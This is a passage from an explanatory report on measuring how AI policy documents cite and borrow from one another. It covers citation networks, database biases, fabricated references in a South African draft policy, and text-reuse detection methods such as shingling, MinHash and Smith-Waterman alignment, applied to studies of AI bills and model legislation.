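Similar circumstances could also have produced similar guidance without copying, so the researchers tested whether a state's population, resources or politics predicted the topics it covered. They found only one significant relationship: states that discuss tribal or Indigenous communities have a far larger share of Native students, a median of 10.3 per cent of enrolment against 0.4 per cent. But with 36 documents, the tests could detect only large effects. The tests also cannot explain agreement on topics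 such as data privacy and academic integrity, because almost every document covers them.

The count of 328 also overstates how many independent sources the states consulted. Code.org helped launch TeachAI, and staff from both organisations wrote TeachAI's toolkit with staff from another nonprofit, Digital Promise. A state that cites all three has three sources on the map, though it may have taken everything from one toolkit. Researchers have to judge whether to merge affiliated organisations, and their choice can change which sources look dominant.

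### What the citations missed

The network doesn't distinguish among the 28 citations of TeachAI. A state's citation counts once, whether the state linked to TeachAI's website in a list of resources or reproduced its template. Memon and colleagues separated adopting from listing only for citations between states. Wyoming is the clearest case, because the map of states shows that it adopted something from Washington but not that it copied TeachAI's template.

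Comparing the texts revealed this wider borrowing. Besides the shared ten-word phrases, Memon and colleagues found 88 nearly identical shared sentences by converting each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and comparing the lists. They conclude that text comparison detects diffusion that explicit citation analysis would miss, and the three states that used or adapted the template support this conclusion. TeachAI published the template for others to use, so the copying went from TeachAI to the states.

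The credits printed in the documents can't replace text comparison either. Fourteen documents have no credits. Of the other 22, 21 cite a nonprofit but only 7 list one as a contributor.

Memon and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They analysed only the latest version of each document, so they can't show when a citation or a borrowed passage first appeared, and 72 per cent of the documents have no version history. They didn't adjust for the extra time that other states had to cite the early publishers. Their yes-or-no coding of topics doesn't record how deeply a document treats each one. They leave the reasons for diffusion to later work.

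### From research papers to government policy

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *How does scientific research influence policymaking?*, mapped a different kind of citation, between policy documents and research articles, on a much larger scale. They collected nearly 10,000 AI-related policy documents and more than 1.6 million links between these and research articles. They sorted the pathways from research to policy into four types, based on whether research affected a policy directly or indirectly and whether there was also a reinforcing effect.

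Indirect influence was important, and much of it passed through intergovernmental organisations. Research from EU countries mainly supported policymaking by those organisations and by the EU itself, while American research supported policy both in the United States and abroad. The natural sciences also played a growing part. If warnings about AI-assisted weapons have followed a similar route, a ministry that learned of them from an international report would cite the report but not the experiments behind it. A map of direct citations alone would then miss the experiments' influence on the ministry.

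Indirect citation links to policy are so common that finding one for a particular paper reveals little. *Influential scientists shape knowledge flows between science and IGO policy* (2025) reports that intergovernmental documents directly cite only 0.71 per cent of the papers published since 2015, but that 93.3 per cent of papers connect to those documents through a chain of citations. An indirect link is informative only when the path is short, many paths converge, or the same specific idea appears at each step.

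### Whose documents governments cite

*Government policy documents across 185 countries largely cite Global North sources* (Ramirez-Ruiz and Senninger, 2026) is the widest citation map so far and covers every policy area. It uses 1,243,768 government documents from the policy database Overton, published between 2000 and 2024 and each with at least one reference. These documents cite 740,742 policy documents and about 3.5 million scholarly works. The researchers matched the cited papers to OpenAlex, an open index of research, to find out where each paper's authors worked.

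Governments in richer countries mostly cite material from home. In the UN's Western European and Others group, excluding the United States, 73 per cent of references to policy documents are domestic, compared with 13.2 per cent in documents from African governments. Thirty countries never appear in another country's references. The subject of a document affects how much foreign or academic material it cites, but in nearly every policy area the cited material comes overwhelmingly from high-income countries.

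Ramirez-Ruiz and Senninger rank countries with an *h-index*, a measure that usually describes a researcher's publications. A country scores 44 if 44 of its documents each have at least 44 citations from foreign governments, and it doesn't have 45 documents with at least 45. The United States scores 44, the United Kingdom 32 and Germany 12. Such a ranking rewards countries that publish a lot, just as in-degree rewards documents that came out early. Dividing the foreign citations by the number of documents that each country contributes to the collection gives a different picture:

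| Country | Documents in the collection | Citations from foreign governments | Citations per 100 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 558,925 | 10,553 | 1.9 |
| United Kingdom | 110,409 | 10,508 | 9.5 |
| Canada | 71,818 | 1,596 | 2.2 |
| Australia | 41,726 | 1,056 | 2.5 |
| Germany | 28,848 | 986 | 3.4 |
| Ireland | 10,653 | 978 | 9.2 |

The United States and the United Kingdom have almost the same number of foreign citations, but the British rate per document is five times as high. Ireland's rate is close to Britain's, with a tenth as many documents. These rates are rough because the collection leaves out documents that cite nothing, which foreign governments can still cite. Even so, the table suggests that the most-cited country does not necessarily have the most persuasive documents. An AI study that ranked governments by raw citations could easily assume that it does.

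Ramirez-Ruiz and Senninger worked from lists of references rather than full texts, so they can't tell how a document used what it cited, and they don't claim to measure influence.

### Statutes and company frameworks

Laws are likely to receive many citations in a citation network but make very few. In the school-guidance study, 29 documents cite FERPA. A statute seldom names the report, foreign law or model bill that inspired it, because legislative drafters write text for courts and agencies to apply, and an acknowledgement would have no legal effect. When one statute does cite another, it is usually to amend it, reuse a definition or prevent a conflict.

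None of these studies measured citations in statutes separately. The nearest figures come from Zheng and Liu, who found citations in 80.4 per cent of government climate documents, compared with 92.7 per cent of those from think tanks and 97.1 per cent of those from intergovernmental organisations. Most reports have far more room for footnotes than a statute, so the share for statutes is probably much lower. In a network of AI instruments, there could be no arrows between the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois even if each legislature had borrowed from the one before.

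Researchers can partly fix this by attaching committee analyses, hearing papers and explanatory notes to each bill. They should label each of these citations with who made it. For SB 53, committee staff wrote the analysis that cites New York's RAISE Act, while the bill's text came from its sponsor and later amendments. A staff citation shows what the committee had available, which may differ from what the sponsor had read.

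Company safety frameworks could supply some of the missing connections, because companies can link to any document in them. If one developer's framework linked to another's where it introduced a cyberattack threshold, the link would show that its drafters knew of the earlier document. Publication dates and similar wording can't prove that. Twelve frameworks allow 132 possible links, counting each direction separately, so one person could check them all. Nobody appears to have published a count of these links. Anyone making one would have to treat each version of a framework as a separate document, because companies revise their frameworks and two frameworks can end up citing each other.

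The text around a company's name may matter more than formal references. Stelling and colleagues found that several developers measure the risk from their own models relative to competitors. Such a clause makes a company's commitments depend on what its rivals do, but a search for references would miss it if it names no rival and cites no document.

The same difficulty affects links between laws and frameworks. As Stelling and colleagues explain, California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, and signatories of the EU Code must supply one to the EU's AI Office. Both therefore refer to frameworks as a class, not to the particular company text from which legislators may have learned what a framework should contain. A network can include a general "company frameworks" category, but an arrow to it won't show whether the list of risks came from Anthropic, OpenAI or neither.

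### What databases leave out

Large citation studies also depend on which documents a database holds. The United States accounts for 40.0 per cent of the documents in Overton, according to *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy*, while Asia, Africa and Latin America are underrepresented. In Ramirez-Ruiz and Senninger's collection, China has 1,726 documents, about half as many as Latvia. This collection would provide very little Chinese material for a study of whether Chinese AI policy drew on Western risk lists, or the reverse.

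Some of the imbalance is self-reinforcing because, as Ramirez-Ruiz and Senninger point out, a document is more likely to appear in Overton if documents already in the database cite it. Governments that publish a lot can therefore influence which foreign texts enter the collection, and documents that circulate mainly among poorer countries may stay out of it.

*Science cited in policy documents* (2024) cautions that matching citations to papers relies heavily on DOIs, the permanent identifiers that publishers assign to articles, so publications without one are largely missed. In AI, that could exclude a company's test results or a safety organisation's evaluation if it appeared only on a website. For a study of frontier AI instruments, a few hundred documents collected by hand would probably be better than a million from a database.

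### Citations that mean little

Some genuine citations are *ceremonial*. They have no effect on the text, but they make a document look well researched, signal respect for another institution or satisfy a rule that policy must be "evidence-based". Ramirez-Ruiz and Senninger, drawing on Carol Weiss's work on how officials use research, note that policymakers in their own data may refer to evidence symbolically because of institutional norms and pressures.

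The evidence on how often this happens is limited. *Quantifying the Relevance of Youth Research Cited in the US Policy Documents* (2025) describes an Australian study by Newson and colleagues, who examined policy documents on preventing childhood obesity. Only 47 per cent of the references concerned obesity research, and most of that research was cited to validate claims. This is a legitimate use of research, but the officials may have settled on the claims before looking for the research.

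Earlier drafts can sometimes settle whether a cited work influenced a passage by showing whether the passage was there before its footnote. If both first appeared in the same draft, the citation is stronger evidence of influence, but it still needs a causal test.

Occasionally the cited work doesn't exist. South Africa withdrew a draft national AI policy in April 2026 after discovering that several of its academic references had apparently been invented by AI, according to Semafor's *South Africa withdraws AI policy over AI-generated sources* (2026). ABP Live's *South Africa Pulled Its AI Policy Because The Research In It Was Fake* put the number at at least six of 67. The minister said the most likely explanation was that someone had included AI-generated citations without checking them properly, according to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy*.

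*South Africa Joins Growing List of Governments Embarrassed by AI Hallucinations* reports that researchers also found 26 incorrect footnotes out of 492 in a 2025 threat report from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The known errors make up about 5 per cent of the references in the ENISA report and about 9 per cent in the South African draft, enough to distort a small citation network.

How invented references distort a citation map depends on how the map is built. A database that matches references to real publications will find no match for an invented article and may drop it without warning. The map then shows no sign of the error, and the document appears to cite fewer sources than it does. A researcher who copies references by hand may add the invented article as a source, and if two documents cite it, they will appear to share a piece of evidence.

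That false connection could still be a useful clue. Two drafting teams can easily find the same real report independently, but they are less likely to invent the same fake one, so a shared fake reference would be a reason to suspect that one team copied the other's reference list. The clue is weaker if both teams used similar AI models, which might have invented the same reference.

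## How does software find copied wording?

Citations didn't show how widely states had borrowed from TeachAI's template for school guidance, so Memon and colleagues had to compare the text. Software can make such comparisons across thousands of documents, using methods developed to catch plagiarism and to compare genes.

Most studies follow roughly the same steps. Researchers clean the texts and split them into passages, use short shared phrases to pick out pairs of passages worth a closer look, and line up the words of each pair. They then discard matches in boilerplate and read the rest themselves. Two invented clauses show what happens along the way:

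- A: "providing expert-level assistance in the creation of a biological weapon"
- B: "giving expert-level assistance in the creation or release of a biological weapon"

Any reader can see that the two are related. It is harder to write a program that finds such a pair among millions without also returning every pair of bills that order an agency to report to Congress.

### Cleaning and splitting the texts

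Matching programs compare characters, so researchers normally convert everything to lower case and remove punctuation, page headers and tables of contents. What else they should remove depends on the subject. *Patterns of Text Reuse in a Scientific Corpus* (Citron and Ginsparg, 2014) compared about 757,000 research papers and deleted the reference lists, since two papers that cite the same works would otherwise seem to share text. *A large dataset of scientific text reuse in Open-Access publications* (Gienapp, Kircheis and colleagues, 2021) searched 4.2 million papers and also removed numbers, to avoid false matches. A study of AI bills should keep numbers, because the cut from 100 deaths to 50 is one of the differences between versions of SB 53.

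Many amended bills print struck-out words beside their replacements. A conversion program that loses the strikethrough merges the old and new wording into a text that no legislator proposed. *A Strong Harness Narrows the Model Gap* (2026), a test of software that converts legislative documents into structured text, gives a separate score for marking exactly which words a bill inserts or strikes.

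Whole bills are usually too long to compare usefully, because one copied page barely changes the overall similarity of two long documents. Wilkerson, Smith and Stramp (2014), in *Tracing the Flow of Policy Ideas in Legislatures*, split every version of every bill from the US Congress of 2009–10 into 119,704 unique sections. Kim, Griggs and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Bill Similarity with Annotated and Augmented Corpora of Bills*, split the same Congress's bills into subsections, which averaged about 155 words. They excluded subsections of 30 words or fewer because the similarity of such short texts is hard to measure. That rule would have excluded both A and B, so it would be a poor fit for a study of short risk definitions.

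### Counting shared shingles

A *shingle* is a run of a fixed number of consecutive words, taken at every position in a text. A text of *n* words has *n − k + 1* shingles of *k* words each. If "expert-level" counts as one word, A has 10 words and therefore 8 three-word shingles, while B has 12 words and 10 shingles. They share five:

- expert-level assistance in
- assistance in the
- in the creation
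- of a biological
- a biological weapon

The Jaccard similarity used earlier for shared sources also works for shingles. A and B have 8 + 10 − 5 = 13 distinct shingles in total, so their similarity is 5/13, or 0.38. *Containment* is the share of one text's shingles that also appear in the other. The containment of A in B is 5/8, or 0.63, and the containment of B in A is 5/10, or 0.50.

Containment is the better measure when the texts differ greatly in length. Suppose B sits inside a long section with 10,000 different shingles, and nothing else in that section matches A. The Jaccard similarity of A and the section is 5/10,003, or about 0.0005, which is too low to stand out, but the containment of A is still 0.63. However, very short texts get high containment scores too easily. The phrase "a biological weapon" has a containment of 1 in B and in any other document that includes it.

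The length of the shingle matters at least as much as the choice of measure:

| Words per shingle | Shingles in A | Shingles in B | Shared | Jaccard | Containment of A in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 12 | 9 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 9 | 11 | 7 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 8 | 10 | 5 | 0.38 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 7 | 9 | 3 | 0.23 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 6 | 8 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| 6 | 5 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The clauses look almost the same when compared by single words, but they have no six-word shingles in common. Comparing single words is a poor choice because it ignores word order. DSSG's *Legislative Influence Detector (LID)*, which describes a tool built by a data-science fellowship to trace copying between state bills, gives the example of "I kicked the ball" and "The ball I kicked", which would look identical. Longer shingles preserve word order and produce fewer coincidental matches. Citron and Ginsparg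 used seven words partly because a six-word phrase, "this paper is organized as follows", appears in tens of thousands of the papers they compared.

A small edit can destroy many shingles, because each word belongs to several of them. If a drafter copies a 100-word passage but changes one word near the middle, ten of its 91 ten-word shingles disappear. If the drafter changes every tenth word, all 91 disappear, although 90 of the 100 words are unchanged.

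### Picking out candidate pairs

Wilkerson and colleagues extracted 119,704 sections, which form about 7.2 billion pairs. They estimated that an off-the-shelf plagiarism program would need more than 2,000 hours to compare every pair, so they used an index to choose which ones to compare.

The index relies on *hashing*. A hash is a number that a program computes from a piece of text, and the same text always produces the same number. The program hashes every shingle and lists the sections that contain it, much as the index of a book lists pages. Two sections that appear together under enough entries become a candidate pair, and the program doesn't need to compare the other pairs.

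Wilkerson and colleagues used ten-word shingles. They discarded shingles that occurred only once or more than 100 times, and kept pairs of sections that shared at least five. Copying 14 consecutive words is enough to produce five shared shingles. The index cut the 7.2 billion pairs to about 1.6 million and the computing time to a couple of hours. A and B would not have made the shortlist, because A has only one ten-word shingle.

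Larger collections need further shortcuts. Citron and Ginsparg used *winnowing*, which keeps only some of the hashes. They kept the shingle with the smallest hash from every stretch of 12 words, which contains six seven-word shingles. Neighbouring stretches often have the same smallest hash, so the index shrank by a factor of about 3.6. The program detects every copied run of 12 words or more, but it may miss a run of 7 to 11. A given count of shared shingles also represents more copied text after winnowing. Citron and Ginsparg estimated that 100 shared shingles then correspond to about 35 sentences. Without winnowing, 100 shared ten-word shingles could come from a single passage of 109 words.

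*MinHash* reduces a passage to a few numbers. The program hashes every shingle in the passage, keeps only the smallest result, and repeats this with several hash functions. Each of the 13 shingles in A and B is equally likely to get the smallest hash. The clauses have the same minimum only when the shingle with the smallest hash is one of the five they share, so the chance is 5/13, which is their Jaccard similarity. With ten hash functions, the chance that at least one minimum matches is 1 − (8/13)¹⁰, or 99 per cent.

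Gienapp and colleagues used ten MinHash values for each 50-word passage, based on single words rather than shingles, and ruled out 84 per cent of all possible pairs of papers. They describe a match as guaranteed once the similarity reaches one in ten, but by the calculation above, the chance at that level is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. Their shortlist therefore probably missed some weak matches.

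When software shortlists documents before comparing them closely, later steps can't find copied wording in the documents it leaves out. The Legislative Influence Detector searches its database for the 100 documents most similar to a given bill and aligns the text of only those. Its designers chose alignment partly because comparing whole documents can miss one page that a lobbyist wrote in a 900-page bill. But the shortlisting search also scores whole documents, so the 900-page bill might never be aligned.

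### Aligning the words

Shingles show that two passages share phrases. *Local alignment* finds the stretch where the two passages match best, even if a drafter inserted, deleted or changed some words. The standard method is the Smith-Waterman algorithm, which biologists have used since 1981 to compare genes and proteins.

The algorithm fills in a grid with a row for each word of A and a column for each word of B. The cell *H(i, j)* holds the best score of any alignment that ends at word *i* of A and word *j* of B. With 2 points for a match and a penalty of 1 for a mismatch or a skipped word, *H(i, j)* is the largest of these four numbers:

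- 0
- *H(i − 1, j − 1)*, plus 2 if the two words match or minus 1 if they differ
- *H(i − 1, j)* − 1, which skips a word in A
- *H(i, j − 1)* − 1, which skips a word in B

An extra row and column of zeros give the calculation somewhere to start. The zero in the list makes the alignment local. Whenever the score would fall below zero, the algorithm starts again from zero, so unrelated text before a copied passage doesn't count against it. For A and B, the best path through the grid runs like this:

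| Words | Points | Running score |
|---|---|---|
| "providing" in A, "giving" in B | Left out of the alignment | 0 |
| "expert-level assistance in the creation" | Five matches, +10 | 10 |
| "or release", in B only | Two skipped words, −2 | 8 |
| "of a biological weapon" | Four matches, +8 | 16 |

The highest-scoring cell in the grid has a score of 16, from nine matches and two gaps. The program recovers the matching passage by tracing the path back from that cell until it reaches a zero.

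This example adds 2 points for each match and subtracts 1 for each error. According to Furnas, in *Text reuse and Paraphrase Detection with Semantical Smith-Waterman Local Alignment*, this 2-to-1 ratio is the most common default. Changing the settings can change the result. If the program subtracted 5 points for each skipped word instead of 1, skipping "or release" would cancel all the points gained before it, and the program would return only "expert-level assistance in the creation", with a score of 10.

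Wilkerson and colleagues aligned characters rather than words, and subtracted 5 points for opening a gap but only half a point for each character in it. One long insertion therefore lowers the score less than many scattered ones, which suits bills because drafters often add a whole phrase. In one of their examples, a failed Senate bill that required employers to give nursing mothers reasonable break time aligns with a section of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health care law, even though the matching text covers only 59 per cent of one section and 55 per cent of the other. A method that scored the two sections as wholes would have rated them as much less similar.

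Alignment handles reordered text poorly because it moves forward through both texts. If a drafter copied three clauses on biological weapons, cyberattack and loss of control but reversed their order, the best alignment would usually cover just one of them. Reordering barely affects shingles, since most of them lie inside a clause. Alignment programs can also be run repeatedly to find further matches. *Contradiction Detection for Rumorous Claims* (Lendvai and Reichel, 2016) did this with pairs of tweets, setting the cells of each alignment to zero once it was found and then searching the grid for the next best.

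Some fuzzy-matching software offers a simpler measure, the *partial ratio*. The software slides the shorter text along the longer one, compares it with each window of the same length, and reports the best match as a percentage. It normally counts characters, but this example counts words to keep the arithmetic simple. A is ten words long. The best ten-word window in B has eight of A's words in the right order, so the score is 80%. The ninth matching word falls outside this window because "or release" takes up two places.

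A partial ratio is a percentage, whereas an alignment score grows with the amount of matching text. The phrase "biological weapon" scores 100 against B on the partial ratio but only 4 on alignment. The partial ratio also works poorly when a copied passage is a small part of both texts. If two 1,000-word sections share one 100-word passage, the alignment score is at least 200 wherever the passage appears. The partial ratio compares the whole of one section with the other, and the copied words make up only a tenth of each.

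### Removing boilerplate

In bills, boilerplate includes the standard sentences that authorise spending, set up commissions and require reports. Boilerplate was the largest category when Wilkerson and colleagues sorted a sample of their alignments by hand.

The simplest filter is a list of section headings that usually introduce boilerplate. Kim and colleagues compiled one and removed 26,055 subsections with those headings. Wilkerson and colleagues trained a classifier on hand-labelled examples and also required every match to contain "shall", "may", "must" or "is amended", because 99.7 per cent of the genuine matches in their sample did, compared with 70 per cent of the others.

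Another approach treats any very frequent phrase as boilerplate, but the result depends on what the researcher counts. Citron and Ginsparg removed a phrase only if at least four groups of authors with no members in common had used it. If they had counted papers instead, they would have removed phrases that a single research group kept reusing, and that reuse was part of what they wanted to measure. Similarly, the ten published texts of the bill SB 53 share much of their language, so a filter that counted each version separately could remove Scott Wiener's own wording as boilerplate.

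Frequency filters are riskier for tracing lists of AI dangers than for finding copied text in research papers. If dozens of drafters copied one definition of catastrophic risk, the definition would become a frequent phrase, and the filter would delete the clearest example of spread in the collection. Citron and Ginsparg accept a version of this risk because copying is rarely that widespread in research papers, and papers with copied text usually share other phrases too. Documents that copy a single definition might share no other phrases, so the software could miss the copying.

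Reducing the weight of common phrases is safer than deleting them. A common method divides the number of passages in the collection by the number that contain the phrase, then takes the logarithm of the result. In a collection of 1,000 passages, a phrase found in 500 of them gets a weight of log₁₀(2), or about 0.3, and one found in 10 gets log₁₀(100), or 2. A match on the rarer phrase then counts for nearly seven times as much, but a match on the common one still counts.

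### Testing the results against human judgement

Researchers judge a detector by its *precision* and *recall*. Precision is the share of flagged pairs that are copied, and recall is the share of copied pairs that the detector flags. If a collection contains 100 copied pairs, and a detector flags 80 pairs, 60 of them correctly, its precision is 60/80, or 75 per cent, and its recall is 60/100, or 60 per cent. A stricter threshold usually raises precision and lowers recall.

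To measure recall and precision, somebody has to read pairs and label them. Wilkerson and colleagues read 3,400 alignments between the Affordable Care Act and other bills. About 16 per cent contained a shared policy idea, which they defined as a similar grant of legal authority. Another 15 per cent contained different ideas. With a minimum alignment score of 1,046 and a boilerplate filter, their method had a recall of 97.3 per cent and a precision of 65 per cent. About one in three flagged pairs was wrong, mostly because the filter missed boilerplate.

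They also report that the method classified 92 per cent of the sample correctly, but a program that flagged nothing would have been right about 84 per cent of the time. The recall figure may be too high. The researchers drew their sample from the longer alignments that the program had already found, so copied passages that the shortlist had dropped could not count as misses.

A threshold of 1,046 requires at least 523 matching characters, or roughly 90 words. A and B would score about 120. The threshold suits whole sections of a health care law, but it would reject nearly every one-sentence definition of an AI risk. *Wikipedia Text Reuse* (2018), which searched for passages copied from the encyclopedia, has a similar limitation because it discarded matches of fewer than 200 words. Longer texts also have more chances to match by accident, so one fixed score can be too strict for short pairs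 and too lenient for long ones. *GNAT* (2023), which applies Smith-Waterman to stories, proposes a way to calculate a score's statistical significance instead.

The right threshold also depends on a bill's subject. Congress receives hundreds of bills that suspend import duties, and two of them may differ only in the few characters giving a textile fibre's thickness, so almost any threshold would treat them as copies. When Wilkerson and colleagues extended their study from one law to the whole Congress, they found about 44,000 alignments above their threshold. Limiting the search to bills introduced before another bill became law left 3,860, and excluding matches in boilerplate and in problem subject areas such as import duties left 2,474.

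Gienapp and colleagues instead favoured precision over recall. They tried many combinations of settings on 10,000 test pairs, some of which contained deliberately disguised copying, and chose eight-word shingles. Precision was 93 per cent and recall was 46 per cent, so their program missed more than half of the planted copying. When the copied text was a summary of the original, recall fell to about 10 per cent. They accepted this because they were compiling statistics on millions of papers, where false matches would do more harm than missed ones. Duan (2025), in *Quantitative Intertextuality from the Digital Humanities Perspective*, recommends the same choice for statistical work and a looser threshold when researchers plan to read every match. The looser threshold suits a study of a few hundred AI instruments, where researchers can read every match.

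Few projects can label every pair in a collection. Duan suggests estimating precision by checking a sample of the flagged pairs, and recall by checking how many known cases the program finds. Anthropic's thirty-day changelog clause follows California's statute almost word for word, so it would be a good known case for frontier AI, and a detector that misses it has settings that are too strict.

Outside evidence can also confirm individual matches. The break-time clause in the health care law aligns with identical House and Senate bills, and the House sponsor, Carolyn Maloney, wrote on her website that the law included a provision of her bill. Wilkerson and colleagues matched 312 of the law's 432 substantive sections to 204 earlier bills. The official list of related bills had only 13 entries, and five of those had contributed nothing. *Text as Policy*, a 2020 article by Linder and colleagues,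 found that alignment scores for state bills also held up against three independent tests of whether the bills proposed similar policies.

### Alignment against early language models

Kim and colleagues tested alignment on a harder task. Their annotators sorted 4,721 pairs of subsections into five grades: identical, almost identical, related, partially related and unrelated. The researchers then tested whether an alignment score could predict the grade, and compared it with three language models they had trained on the labelled pairs.

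Each method received a *macro F1* score. F1 combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), and macro F1 averages it over the five grades, so rare grades count as much as common ones. Alignment scored 37.7 out of 100. The language models scored between 73.7 and 76.9, and the best of them reached 79.9 after extra training on artificial pairs.

The gap is large, but the test favoured the language models in two ways. Kim and colleagues chose pairs that another language model had rated as very similar in meaning, and about half of these were unrelated. Alignment also had to sort pairs into five grades using one number, which is harder than deciding whether a passage was copied. The gap narrowed when the researchers tested 1,091 of the section pairs that Wilkerson and colleagues had labelled. The language model put 52.4 per cent of pairs in the right category and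 alignment 42.8 per cent, but their scores correlated almost equally well with the human labels, at 0.58 and 0.575. Alignment was nearly as good for ranking pairs so that a person can read the most promising ones first.

*Transformer Encoder for Social Science* (2022) reported an F1 of 0.79 with a newer model on the same set of labelled pairs, roughly level with the best earlier result. Current language models are far more capable than any of those tested, so these results are a poor guide to how alignment would compare with a current model.

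Newer language models have also made copying easier to disguise. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) tested detectors on news reports that language models had rewritten. Overlap in names and other specific entities revealed copying as reliably as, or more reliably than, any other single standard measure. In a bill, statute numbers and dollar thresholds might survive rewording in the same way. Another option is to use sentence embeddings to compare meaning rather than wording.

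### What a high score can hide

An alignment score doesn't show which text copied the other. A and B score 16 in either order, because skipping "or release" in B lowers the score by the same amount whether B's drafter added the words or A's drafter cut them. Containment does change with the order, from 0.63 to 0.50, but only because B is longer. That doesn't show which text came first, since a short text could be an extract from a long one or the source that the long one expanded.

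The direction of copying has to be worked out from dates. Citron and Ginsparg drew their arrows from the earlier paper to the later one. Gienapp and colleagues label the papers in each pair *a* and *b*, and warn that the labels don't show which came first. Dates are harder to use for bills, because other legislators can copy a bill before it becomes law. Wilkerson and colleagues acknowledge that their results for the whole Congress don't deal with this problem. Solving it would mean checking which passages of the eventual law were already in the bill when its sponsor introduced it.

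A copy can also score high after its meaning has changed. An exact copy of a 100-word section that says a developer "shall" publish its safety tests scores 200 with the settings used above. Changing "shall" to "may" turns the duty into a choice, but the copy still has 99 matches and one mismatch, so it scores 197. Inserting "not" after "shall" turns the duty into a ban but lowers the score by only one point, to 199. The cut from 100 deaths to 50 in SB 53 would lower the score by three points, the same as replacing "big" with "large".

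Furnas proposes penalizing mismatches less when two words are close in meaning, such as "providing" and "giving". This wouldn't help much with legal duties, and he suggests that a later version could give extra weight to the difference between compulsory and optional wording. Kim and colleagues point to another small change with large consequences, from a tax "credit" to a tax "exemption".

Lendvai and Reichel compared the wording of tweets about four crises, including contradictory pairs, such as pairs that gave different death tolls for the same attack. Contradictory pairs generally had less overlap than pairs that agreed, but more than pairs that neither agreed nor contradicted each other. Software that measures overlap will therefore score a clause that was copied and reversed more like one that agrees with the original than like an unrelated one.

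The remedy is to read the differences as well as the matches. An alignment program already records every mismatch and gap, so it can print them beside the score. Negations, numbers and the words "shall", "may" and "must" are worth checking first, then changes to list items. In the invented pair, the only substantive difference is "or release", which extends the clause from making a biological weapon to using one.

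## What have studies of copied wording in AI bills found?

Researchers were looking for copied wording in American legislation before there were many AI bills. In an October 2015 article, Wilkerson and colleagues looked for the sources of a law's contents, which its sponsor's name doesn't reveal. Every Republican in Congress opposed the Affordable Care Act, yet Republicans had sponsored about a quarter of the 204 earlier bills whose text matches parts of it. Only four of those 204 bills became law, so a search limited to enacted laws would have missed the other 200.

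The health care law was an easy case in one respect, because nobody could have copied its text from an earlier version of the same bill, as they can with most bills. The Senate had put the text into an unrelated bill about mortgages late in the process.

In *Text as Policy*, Linder and colleagues applied this approach to about 500,000 state bills from 2008 to 2015. They aligned each bill with the 500 most similar to it, excluding pairs from the same state. In one of their examples, a single long sentence about a tax credit scored 110. Only 1.3 million of about 225 million alignments, fewer than one in a hundred, scored above 100. States that earlier research had found often imitated one another shared more text than other pairs, which suggests that the scores reflect real borrowing. Republican bills from different states also resembled one another more than Democratic bills did.

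Other researchers started from the model bills that organisations write for legislators. In *Capturing Business Power Across the States with Text Reuse*, Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin compared nearly 1,000 leaked proposals from a leading business lobbying group with all state legislation from 1995 to 2013. They estimate that legislators derived 10,370 bills from these proposals and enacted 1,573 of them. The derived bills made up about 0.8 per cent of all bills introduced and 0.7 per cent of all bills enacted, so they passed at roughly the same rate as other bills. Legislatures with few staff and short sessions were more likely to use the group's proposals.

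In 2019, *USA Today*, the *Arizona Republic* and the Center for Public Integrity published a two-year investigation that found copycat bills in every state. Splinter's *State Politics Are Completely Broken* reports that they found at least 10,000 bills in eight years that were almost entirely copied from model legislation. Industry groups had pushed more than 4,000 of these for their own benefit. The overall total is close to Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin's, but the two don't confirm each other, because the journalists covered many organisations over a much shorter period.

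### Three templates and 1,804 bills

The largest published search of AI bills for copied wording also starts from model bills. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and Brown University released its results in January 2026 in *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2025). The researchers collected 1,804 bills introduced between January 2023 and mid-April 2025, 240 of them in Congress and the rest in the states and Washington, D.C. They searched for terms such as "artificial intelligence", "facial recognition" and "foundation model", then filtered out most bills that mentioned a term only in passing.

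They compared these bills with three templates. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, an advocacy group, published the first, the Online Civil Rights Act, in December 2023. Workday, which sells human resources software, reportedly wrote and promoted the second. The third came from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative organisation that supplies model bills to state legislators.

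Software split each template into sentences and ignored any shorter than ten words. It then used the partial ratio to score each remaining sentence against its best match in each bill. A bill counted as "highly similar" to a template if at least ten of the template's sentences scored 80 per cent or more.

| Template | 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to mid-April | Where the similar bills appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
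| Lawyers' Committee | 4 | 3 | 5 | Congress 5; Illinois, Massachusetts and New York 2 each; Washington 1 |
| Workday | 3 | 5 | 1 | Illinois 3; California 2; New York, Oklahoma, Rhode Island and Washington 1 each |
| ALEC | 0 | 2 | 2 | Indiana, North Carolina, Texas and Utah 1 each |

The table contains 25 matches, so at most 1.4 per cent of the bills were highly similar to any of the three templates. The share of AI bills that contain copied text could be higher, because Pham and colleagues did not compare every bill with every other. A bill that copied heavily from Colorado or California would not appear in the table unless its wording also matched one of the templates.

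The dates also make it hard to tell which text was copied from which. The Lawyers' Committee published its template only in December 2023, so most of the four 2023 bills that match it probably came first. ALEC finished its template in August 2024, after most state legislatures had ended their main sessions, so the two matching bills from that year may also be older than the template. In these cases, the groups could have borrowed from the bills, or both the bills and the templates could have drawn on something earlier.

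Pham and colleagues don't know when Workday first shared its template with legislators, so they can't say whether the template shaped the matching bills of 2023 or the bills shaped the template. They say this uncertainty illustrates how hard it is to determine causality in policy diffusion.

### A missing section in the AI Civil Rights Act

Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues (2026) explain in *Making Sense of AI Policy Using Computational Tools* that one of the matches, a US Senate bill called the AI Civil Rights Act of 2024, was explicitly based on the template. Because this link is already known, the pair is a useful check on the method, like the known cases that Duan recommends for estimating recall.

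The researchers compared every sentence of the template with every sentence of the bill and plotted the scores on a grid, with darker squares for closer matches. If two texts are identical, the dark squares form a diagonal line from the first sentence to the last. The line for the AI Civil Rights Act is nearly complete, but it breaks at the template's Title III, on data security, because that section did not carry over into the bill.

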